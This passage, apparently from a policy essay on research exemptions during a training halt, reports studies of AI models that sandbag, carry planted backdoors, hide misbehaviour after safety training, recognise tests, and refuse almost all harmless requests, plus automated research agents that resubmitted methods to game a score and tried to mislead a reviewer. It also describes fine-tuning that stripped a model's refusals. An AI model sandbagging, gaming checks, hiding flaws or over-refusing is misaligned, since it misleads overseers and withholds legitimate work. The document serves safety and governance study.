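A better rule would depend on how researchers obtained the added numbers, not where they are stored. It could define a weight update as any set of numbers that someone fits by training, or derives from a trained branch, and then uses to alter the halted model's output. All adapters would then count, and so would the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained. The patterns that Gurnee and colleagues removed would not count, because they came from an average over ordinary text, not from training towards a result.

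Some cases would still be arguable. A researcher who tries a thousand calculated vectors and keeps the one that most improves the model's hacking is training it by trial and error. The same is true of a researcher who does this with a thousand prompts, but a rule that counted prompts as weight updates would ban ordinary testing.

| Research | What changes | Weight update under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
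| Behavioural tests | The input | No |
| Probes and interpretability | A separate reading tool | No |
| Steering with a calculated vector | Activations, while the model runs | No, but it can change behaviour a lot |
| Steering with a trained vector | Activations, while the model runs | Yes |
| Low-rank adapter | Extra weights beside the original | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, unlearning or RL | Some or all of a branch's weights | Yes |

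### Research that needs weight updates

Researchers can test a monitor or a restriction on the model's tools without changing its weights, but if a safety measure is itself a kind of training, they have to train the model to test it. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, took partly finished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5, added a question asking the model to reflect, and fine-tuned it on reflections that followed Anthropic's written principles. The model then behaved better on tasks where nobody asked it to reflect. A lens used to read the model's activations now produced words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing the patterns behind those words undid most of the improvement. The activations helped explain the improvement, but the researchers had to train the model first to produce it.

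Researchers also train flaws into models on purpose to see whether their tools can find the flaws. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Gurnee and colleagues compared a clean model with three versions of a flawed one on 40 ordinary coding requests and counted deception-related words, such as "fake" and "secretly", in the lens output. At the start of the clean model's answers, the lens showed almost none. For the flawed model, the count was already substantial after fine-tuning on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, rose after RL on coding, and fell somewhat after safety training.

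Read-only research still depends on someone having changed a model's weights, because researchers need a clean and a flawed version to compare before they can tell whether the word "secretly" indicates a flaw. They can make most of these changes on older models, where an extra flaw is less dangerous. But a tool that works on an older model might still fail on the halted one, and the most direct way to check is to plant a known flaw in a branch of the halted model and test the tool there.

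The third use is elicitation by fine-tuning. A model may have a skill that it doesn't show when asked, either because it refuses or because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training can bring out hidden skills. The researchers trained each model to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

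Greenblatt and colleagues could often recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, by training on a single good demonstration. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When they had no good demonstrations but could tell which answers were correct, RL often worked too, though only if the locked model already gave enough correct answers to reinforce.

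The models were small and the lock was artificial, so a skill that a model hides for its own reasons may be harder to bring out. Good demonstrations may also be lacking when they are most needed. If a halted model can do something that no expert can, nobody can write a correct example for it to copy.

OpenAI went beyond hidden skills and tried to make a model more dangerous, to learn what a skilled attacker could do with the weights of gpt-oss-120b before it released them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. OpenAI first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. It also used RL to train the model to search the web for biology tasks, and separately trained it on 264 practice hacking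 challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one, the released model had scored zero only because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing, so the released model probably already had much of this ability. The hacking scores barely changed, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The hacking failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, and the model had already been trained extensively for such work. Overall, the altered models scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI did not rate as High risk in either area.

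This work on gpt-oss was safety research, and it helped OpenAI decide that it could release the model. It also meant deliberately raising a dangerous capability with the company's best training methods. An exemption for all safety research would allow the same on a halted model, where there is less reason to do it. OpenAI expected outsiders to be able to train gpt-oss, but they can train a halted model only if its weights are stolen or released, and the trigger has already shown that the model is dangerous. Finding hidden skills with a few demonstrations seems easier to justify than a long RL run to find out how much more dangerous the model could become.

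### The case for read-only research

The main argument for a read-only exemption is that it is simple to enforce. An inspector has to find out whether somebody trained the model, which is easier than judging why. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every number in a file, shows whether the stored weights have changed. It would not reveal an altered copy elsewhere or a steering vector added while the model runs, so the inspector would have to look for those as well.

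One argument for a read-only exemption is that running tests creates no new model, whereas experiments like OpenAI's leave behind one with fewer refusals and more dangerous skills. The need to preserve the original model for study is a weaker argument. It justifies keeping a reference copy, but it doesn't justify banning branches, because digital copies are exact and researchers can train one without affecting the original.

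Read-only research may underestimate what the model can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, came close to testing this. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests, and a second team had to find those two. In the first phase, the second team could not train the models. After 160 person-hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones.

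In the second phase the team could train each model on up to sixteen demonstrations. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training sometimes improved the honest models too. But training on a single correct demonstration brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. This result matters more if the aim is to learn how dangerous a model is, rather than whether it was hiding something. The method worked only when the demonstration came from the test on which the model was sandbagging, so researchers would have to know which test that was.

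Taylor and colleagues' first phase was somewhat stricter than a sensible read-only exemption, because it also ruled out tools that use a backward pass. The first team designed its models to defeat detection. The Jacobian lens appeared seven months later. Read-only methods might do better today, but the result still gives little reason to rely on them alone.

The other objection is that a read-only rule leaves safety training untested on the model that most needs it. How much this matters depends on how long the halt lasts. In a pause of a few weeks, researchers could spend all their time running and inspecting the model. If the halt is meant to last until the model is safe, a permanent read-only rule defeats the halt's purpose, because developers can never change the model. They could make it safer to use only by putting restrictions around it.

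### A reference copy and registered branches

A compromise is to keep an untouched reference copy and let researchers train registered branches. Before training a branch, they would record which copy it came from, what they planned to do and who would have access. Afterwards, they would add the training data, the compute used and the result of re-testing its capabilities. They would then delete the branch or seal it so that nobody could run it without new permission.

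If a branch scores higher at hacking in its re-test, researchers can run the same test again on the reference copy to see whether training raised the score or the test had changed. They can also start again from that copy if an experiment goes wrong. Both uses require the developer to keep the reference copy available for research instead of locking it away.

Deleting a branch is safer than sealing it but makes the research harder to check, because another team can't examine the branch for flaws the first team missed. If researchers keep the data, code and settings, they can usually train a similar branch from the reference copy, though it may not be identical. Deletion therefore suits routine branches that others can easily rebuild. It is better to seal a branch with a surprising result, such as a new kind of deception.

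OpenAI's altered versions of gpt-oss are a partial precedent. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an internal safety group's review of the testing and states that the company is not releasing the altered versions. But withholding a branch from the public does not fully seal it, since employees may still be able to run it. Taylor and colleagues published their sandbagging models so that others could study them, but they had started from a model whose weights were already public. Publishing a branch of a halted model would release the halted model itself.

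Each extra copy gives thieves another target. Suppose ten branches are stored in ten separate places, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is almost 10%. If all ten are in the same well-guarded cluster, one break-in could expose them all, but each new copy adds much less to the chance of a break-in. The number of places and the number of people with access probably matter more than the number of branches.

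A branch fine-tuned to remove refusals or bring out hacking skill is more dangerous if stolen than the reference copy, because the thief does not have to do the fine-tuning. It is also the easiest for a dishonest employee to misuse. These branches need the tightest access and the earliest deletion date.

Storing a branch as an adapter avoids making another full copy. The illustrative model's weights take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, and an adapter could be thousands of times smaller. An adapter is useless without the original model, but its size would make it much easier to smuggle out, and anybody who already had the reference copy would need nothing else. Steering vectors carry the same risk and may also work on other models. When Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between related models, the best result was 94% of the gain from the receiving model's own vectors, and the worst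 was a loss of performance. The register would therefore have to include adapters and trained vectors, and deleting a branch would have to include deleting them.

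## Can safety fine-tuning be allowed without making the model more capable?

Safety fine-tuning is probably the easiest weight update to defend under a training halt. Most measurements show that it reduces a model's abilities somewhat, and few show any gains. However, researchers have mostly checked whether safety training makes a model worse at other things, because companies selling models worry about that. The usual checks are poorly suited to finding capability gains, which would be the concern for a regulator enforcing a halt.

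### How a model learns from examples and preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, researchers collect prompts and write or select a good answer to each. A good answer might refuse to explain how to make a poison, or admit that the model doesn't know something. The training program runs the model on a prompt and its answer, and records the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer. It then calculates a number called the loss:

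L = −Σ log p(aₜ | x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and aₜ is the t-th token of the answer. A token the model gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 0.5 adds 0.7. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next examples. It usually leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can train a separate reward model to predict these choices and then use it as the grader in RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor RL. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model fairly close to the original.

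*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using supervised examples and then preferences. The examples covered about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings of answers to another 33,000. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The final training runs took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

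It's debatable whether this made GPT-3 more capable. The model probably learned few new facts, and its scores on some reading and translation tests fell. But it became better at answering questions about code and following instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in the fine-tuning data. It also wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 did when researchers asked for it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows instructions better is easier to misuse. Following instructions better therefore counts as a gain in capability if the concern is what somebody could do with the model.

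A halted model that already follows instructions well would gain much less from another round of the same training, so the timing of the halt matters. If a model fails its tests straight after pre-training, ordinary preference training could turn it into a usable assistant or hacking tool, and a developer could honestly call that training alignment.

The examples can also add ability directly. Answers with long, careful reasoning can teach a model to reason for longer, sometimes with very little data. Answers written by an expert or a stronger model may contain facts and techniques the model lacked. For instance, a demonstration of how to handle a dangerous virus safely can also teach the model how to work with the virus.

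### When alignment scores measure capability

A less obvious problem with preference training is that people prefer better answers. If raters reward correctness and useful detail along with good conduct, the training pushes the model towards all three.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how far this confusion extends to the tests researchers use. They combined chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on tests presented as measures of alignment.

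Scores on "alignment" measures often rose with capability. The correlation with capability was 79% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so these two measures tracked capability roughly as well as another capability test would. An exemption for any training that raises alignment scores would therefore permit a lot of ordinary product development.

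Ren and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after safety training, so their result doesn't show that safety training makes a model more capable. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also mostly measure helpfulness, which is different from what refusal training teaches. Still, Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess in advance which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, which is a good reason to check each one before an exemption relies on it.

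### Capability before and after safety training

Recent studies that compare the same model before and after safety fine-tuning usually look for a loss of ability, known as an alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The dataset that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further studies with similar results, one of which found a better balance between safety and ability when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning.

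The size of the loss varies a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) tests two models, each with its alignment adjustment set to zero and then turned up. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.2% to 65.5%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama rose by 0.2 points and Qwen fell by 2.1. Both models improved by several points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

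The loss may also be avoidable. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers can train refusals into a reasoning model through a low-rank adapter without this loss. That would help developers, but it would also mean that nobody enforcing a halt could count on safety training to weaken a dangerous model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one falls when the other rises. It also discusses evidence that some safety training changes refusals more readily than the underlying knowledge, but calls this a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, refusal training has little effect on capability in either direction.

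The definition of the tax shows why the existing evidence is incomplete. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the safety tax equals the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and a model whose reasoning stays level or improves has a tax of zero. With R for the reasoning score:

safety tax = max(0, R before − R after)

This formula is enough for a developer, but it gives zero for both a ten-point gain and no change, and those are very different results under a halt.

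An experiment in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a gain can appear. The researchers trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a misleading hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named a particular answer. They then fine-tuned the cheating models on 1,000 other questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.

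| Model and stage | Correct, no hint | Correct, misleading hint | Switched to the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| After training to cheat | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |

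The last column counts only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. On questions without hints, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B did no better than the original model, but almost 12 points better than the cheating model. Qwen did not recover in this way. With 200 test questions, a difference of a point or two means little, but a 12-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

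Under a halt, the misbehaving model is the reference copy, so a branch could score higher because safety fine-tuning restored an ability that the misbehaviour had masked. Good elicitation might have found that ability in the reference copy already, in which case the fine-tuning has added little danger. But the models also became better than the originals at ignoring misleading hints, and this improvement may have come partly from copying a stronger model, since GPT-5 had written the reasoning in the training examples. A rule based only on the purpose of the run would not account for this.

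Some alignment failures are also failures of competence. A model that stops inventing facts, or stops obeying instructions hidden in a web page, is safer for its user. It can also work longer without going wrong, which would help it in a cyberattack.

### The automated researchers' fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the broadest recent test of small safety fine-tuning runs. In it, AI agents looked for ways to train away ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

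For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the training program. A separate monitor checked the code before the agent could run it. The agent then trained a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

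Every method changed the model's weights. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers to prompts that didn't pressure it to agree. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. The jailbreak methods combined safety fine-tuning with an edit to the activation direction associated with refusing.

Safety training can target a specific behavior, as one method for reducing deception shows. When asked neutrally, the small model answered that Canberra was the capital of Australia, but it would say Sydney if a user pressed it to. The agent collected the model's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also built pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without ignoring everything a user added.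 The dataset had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Training changed only an adapter on the model's attention layers, and the agent then merged the adapter into the weights.

For all ten failures, the best methods beat the original model on a further benchmark, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

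Each method could use one Nvidia H200 chip for about half an hour. At half of the chip's peak speed, that is roughly 9×10^17 FLOP. The illustrative halted model is 70 to 250 times larger than these small models, so the same training would take between 6×10^19 and 2×10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft requires approval. But finding a good method may take much more compute than a single run. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and trying that many on the illustrative model would take at least 10^23 FLOP, which is the draft's post-training limit if inspectors add the runs together.

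The side effects were mostly losses. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points with the fix for reward hacking and by 5 with the fix for social bias. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases. Anthropic says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the paper's appendix makes. There, Chen and colleagues explain that their tests would miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points and can only rule out a collapse.

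These results are fairly reassuring for a research exemption, because training against a specific failure didn't produce a large general improvement. But the capability check disqualified a method only if a score clearly fell, so a method that made the model much better at mathematics would have passed. The tests also covered only knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. If a model triggered a halt by breaking into computer networks, these tests wouldn't measure whether fine-tuning had made it better at that.

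Refusals, by contrast, can make a model look less capable than it is. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single jailbreak benchmark, some of the highest-scoring methods made the model refuse almost everything. In the worst case, it complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Such a model would do badly on a hacking test without having lost any skill. The work on password-locked models showed that a few demonstrations can bring such a skill back, so researchers would have to get past the refusals before concluding that a branch was less capable.

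Another experiment more closely resembles a halt. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which contained about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, training the illustrative model on them would take about 7×10^18 FLOP. This suggests that an older model can do useful safety fine-tuning on a stronger one, so the halted model would not have to do research on itself.

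Automated research brings its own problems. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing results with systematic errors that nobody notices. This is less likely when a benchmark can settle whether a fix worked, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures with such benchmarks. A halted model may have a failure that has no benchmark yet.

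### Narrow examples with broad effects

Research on emergent misalignment suggests that reading the examples in a fine-tuning run would not be enough for inspectors to judge it. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

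Later work found the same effect in several families of models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes studies that produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations, in one case with the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call the effect broad but uneven, because a model may answer some questions terribly and others normally.

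None of this evidence shows that narrow training makes a model more capable. It matters for an exemption because training can change behaviour unrelated to the subject of the examples. Researchers who plant a flaw in a branch to test their tools, or train it on a few bad demonstrations, may end up with a model that behaves badly in ways they did not intend. The re-test of a branch therefore has to cover much more than the behaviour researchers set out to change.

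### Can training hide the cause of misbehaviour?

A more serious objection is that safety fine-tuning may teach a model to stop showing a bad behaviour without removing its cause. The model would then look safer than it was, and researchers could no longer observe the behaviour they needed to study.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training, which trains a model against prompts that bring out its bad behaviour. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behaviour survived every method, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that certain behaviours of this kind can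 persist and that adversarial training may make a model better at recognising the cue. The cautious claim seems right, because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and an accidental flaw may be easier or harder to remove.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, have since studied flaws that spread without anyone planting a cue. They fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment, caused by training on insecure code, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate was about ten times higher when a prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code, which resembled the original training.

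The tenfold higher rate was still only 0.41% of answers, so the later training had removed most of the problem and hidden only a small remainder. The same researchers found much more hidden misbehaviour when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o looked fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions that used the coding format. A developer who adds safety examples to a training mixture that contains a few bad ones may therefore be in a worse position than one who corrects the model afterwards.

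Further training can also undo a fix. He and colleagues continued to train their corrected models, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems, and found that supervised fine-tuning had often suppressed the bad behaviour only shallowly, so that it returned easily. They proposed a form of RL that starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. This fix lasted longer in most settings, but supervised fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining better in one setting, where a clear cue triggered cheating in the smaller model.

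The risk of losing evidence does not justify a ban on safety fine-tuning, as long as researchers train only branches of the model and keep the reference copy. They can then compare each branch with the reference copy to see what the training changed.

The objection is stronger when someone wants to end the halt because a branch now passes its tests. The branch may still misbehave in situations the tests don't cover, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected methods that increased their larger models' awareness of being tested. Researchers should also test a branch in conditions that resemble the original misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues knew which conditions to try because they had chosen the bad examples themselves. For a halted model, the best guide to those conditions may be the records of the incident or test that triggered the halt.

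### Which safety fine-tuning to allow

The safest fine-tuning runs to allow are short ones that teach a model to decline dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, using answers the model wrote itself. These runs give the model little new knowledge or practice at the dangerous skill. Training a model to resist hidden instructions or stop inventing facts deserves more scrutiny, since it can make the model more reliable at every task. General preference training for helpfulness is hard to justify under an exemption, particularly for a model that has had only pre-training.

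The source of the examples matters as much as their purpose. Chen and colleagues barred their agents from using answers written by a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods drew on the small model's own output. An exemption could adopt the same ban, but it would also need to exclude worked solutions in the area that triggered the halt, even when the model wrote them itself. For example, fine-tuning a model on its own successful hacking attempts trains it to hack, even if the run is labelled safety fine-tuning.

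Capability checks would have to measure gains as well as losses, include the skill that triggered the halt, and use enough questions to detect a modest change. Some safety tests should also be withheld from the researchers until the end. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for one test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two related tests that were not used to develop it, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

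## Can unlearning remove the capability that triggered the halt?

Current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it, and a little further training brings it back. This is a problem because unlearning, which is meant to make a model less capable, looks even easier to permit than safety fine-tuning. If a model triggered a halt by knowing too much about dangerous viruses, researchers could train a branch to forget virology, repeat the test and ask to have the halt lifted for that branch, even if the knowledge was only hidden. The most robust method for an existing model takes most of the compute needed to train a new one.

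### How unlearning works

Researchers start with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common ways of using them:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The program minimises L = −L(forget) + L(retain), so it trains the model backwards on the dangerous text and normally on the rest.
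- Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it meets text from the forget set, which makes its answers uninformative.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations. It pushes them in a random direction when the model processes the forget set, and keeps them close to the original model's on the retain set.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test that many later studies use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The biology questions cover harmless knowledge related to bioweapons, so a low score is only indirect evidence that a model is safe. The test is also easy to game. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025)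 found that always choosing the longest of the four answers to a biology question gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

These methods need little compute. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports unlearning biology from an 8-billion-parameter model with at most 3,200 short passages. One pass over that much text would take about 5×10^18 FLOP on the illustrative halted model, a two-thousandth of the amount at which the MIRI draft requires approval. The forget set may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a forget set about real weapons would be dangerous to keep.

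Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested 12 methods on dangerous material, permitted material from the same fields, and general text. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did not affect general text but raised perplexity on the permitted biology and cybersecurity text about a hundredfold. Three other methods changed almost nothing, so a developer could apply unlearning and still have practically the same model.

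Training meant to suppress knowledge occasionally has the opposite effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on documents full of false biology, expecting the models' scores on dangerous biology to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect the documents made the models better at guessing. A branch therefore needs a capability re-test even after an update meant to weaken that capability.

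Some methods avoid weight updates. *K-Bench* (2026) describes techniques that edit activations or filter the model's reasoning while it runs. These preserve general ability better than weight updates do, but they may block the answer without removing the knowledge. Many of them would be legal under a read-only exemption.

### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

If a model stops answering questions about a subject, it may have lost the knowledge or merely learned not to use it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test to tell the difference. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of various 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If the model could answer those questions, the answers must still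 have been in its weights, since the retraining facts would barely have helped it work them out.

They measured the result like this:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trained the model on wrong answers. These figures are for models that had kept most of their other knowledge. When Deeb and Roger made RMU strong enough to ruin the model's performance on the material it was supposed to keep, retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material.

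This retraining takes very little compute. If each question is 100 tokens long, six passes over 628 questions would take about 10^18 FLOP on the illustrative model, one ten-thousandth of the MIRI draft's approval threshold.

Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. A capability that a halted model acquired in post-training might therefore be easier to remove than one from pre-training. But this evidence comes from a single dataset of simple facts, and a complicated skill may behave differently.

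Che and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering with their weights or activations. The table shows four of the eight methods. MT-Bench measures how well the model holds a conversation.

| Model | Biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
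| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering brought seven of the eight unlearned models back to scores between 57% and 71%. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning. The eighth model, which used Tamper Attack Resistance, resisted tampering but could hardly write fluently. Prompts alone never raised an unlearned model's score above 39%, so a re-test using only prompts would have made all eight look much safer than they were.

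Newer methods have improved on this somewhat. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists relearning better than several older methods, though not as well as retraining without the unwanted data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that, among models that initially forgot equally well, its method leaves less knowledge for an attacker to recover. But *BLADE* (2026), whose method beat seven others on one test of forgetting invented biographies, reports that the forgetting still weakens after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou cite another 2026 study in which one fine-tuning step was enough.

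The knowledge can also return by accident. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became worse at answering questions after it was made to forget a set of news articles. When it was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions to correct this, its knowledge of the news came back too.

Studies disagree about which later training restores unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that the form of the sentences is the deciding factor. Examples in the same format restored the forgotten answers even when they were about different people, while examples about the same people in another format did not. An earlier benchmark had concluded that topic was the main factor, and in *Beyond Forgetting* unrelated examples restored nothing. Until researchers settle this, nobody can list the safe updates for an unlearned branch. Developers would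 have to re-test it after every change, including safety fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save memory. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that quantization can restore knowledge without any training.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that helps explain why unlearning is so shallow. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone to show what perfect removal of Korean would look like. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's output on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

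When the researchers taught both models Korean, the bilingual one still learned it much faster. But a model that started from random weights, and had been trained in the same way to imitate the English-only model, learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. Training a model to match the behaviour of one that lacks a skill doesn't remove the skill, because the old weights still hold it.

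Lee and colleagues propose unlearning first and then distilling. They apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh model with random weights to imitate the result. The fresh model learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs but picks up little of the unwanted capability that remains beneath them. They tried this with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU. To simulate an attack, they retrained each distilled model on the unwanted skill for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result. All the distilled models relearned the skill more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and some were almost as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

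Training a fresh model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the original weights is lost, from none at 0 to all at 1. The setting β controls the size of the noise and matters less. After the damage, researchers train the model to imitate the undamaged version until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the material it should keep. More damage destroys more hidden knowledge but makes the repair take longer.

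At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute that retraining would take. For the illustrative model, that is about 2×10^26 FLOP, or 47 days on 100,000 H100 chips. This is 2,000 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training and almost 70 times the illustrative 1% cap, and it would exceed the European threshold of a third of the original compute.

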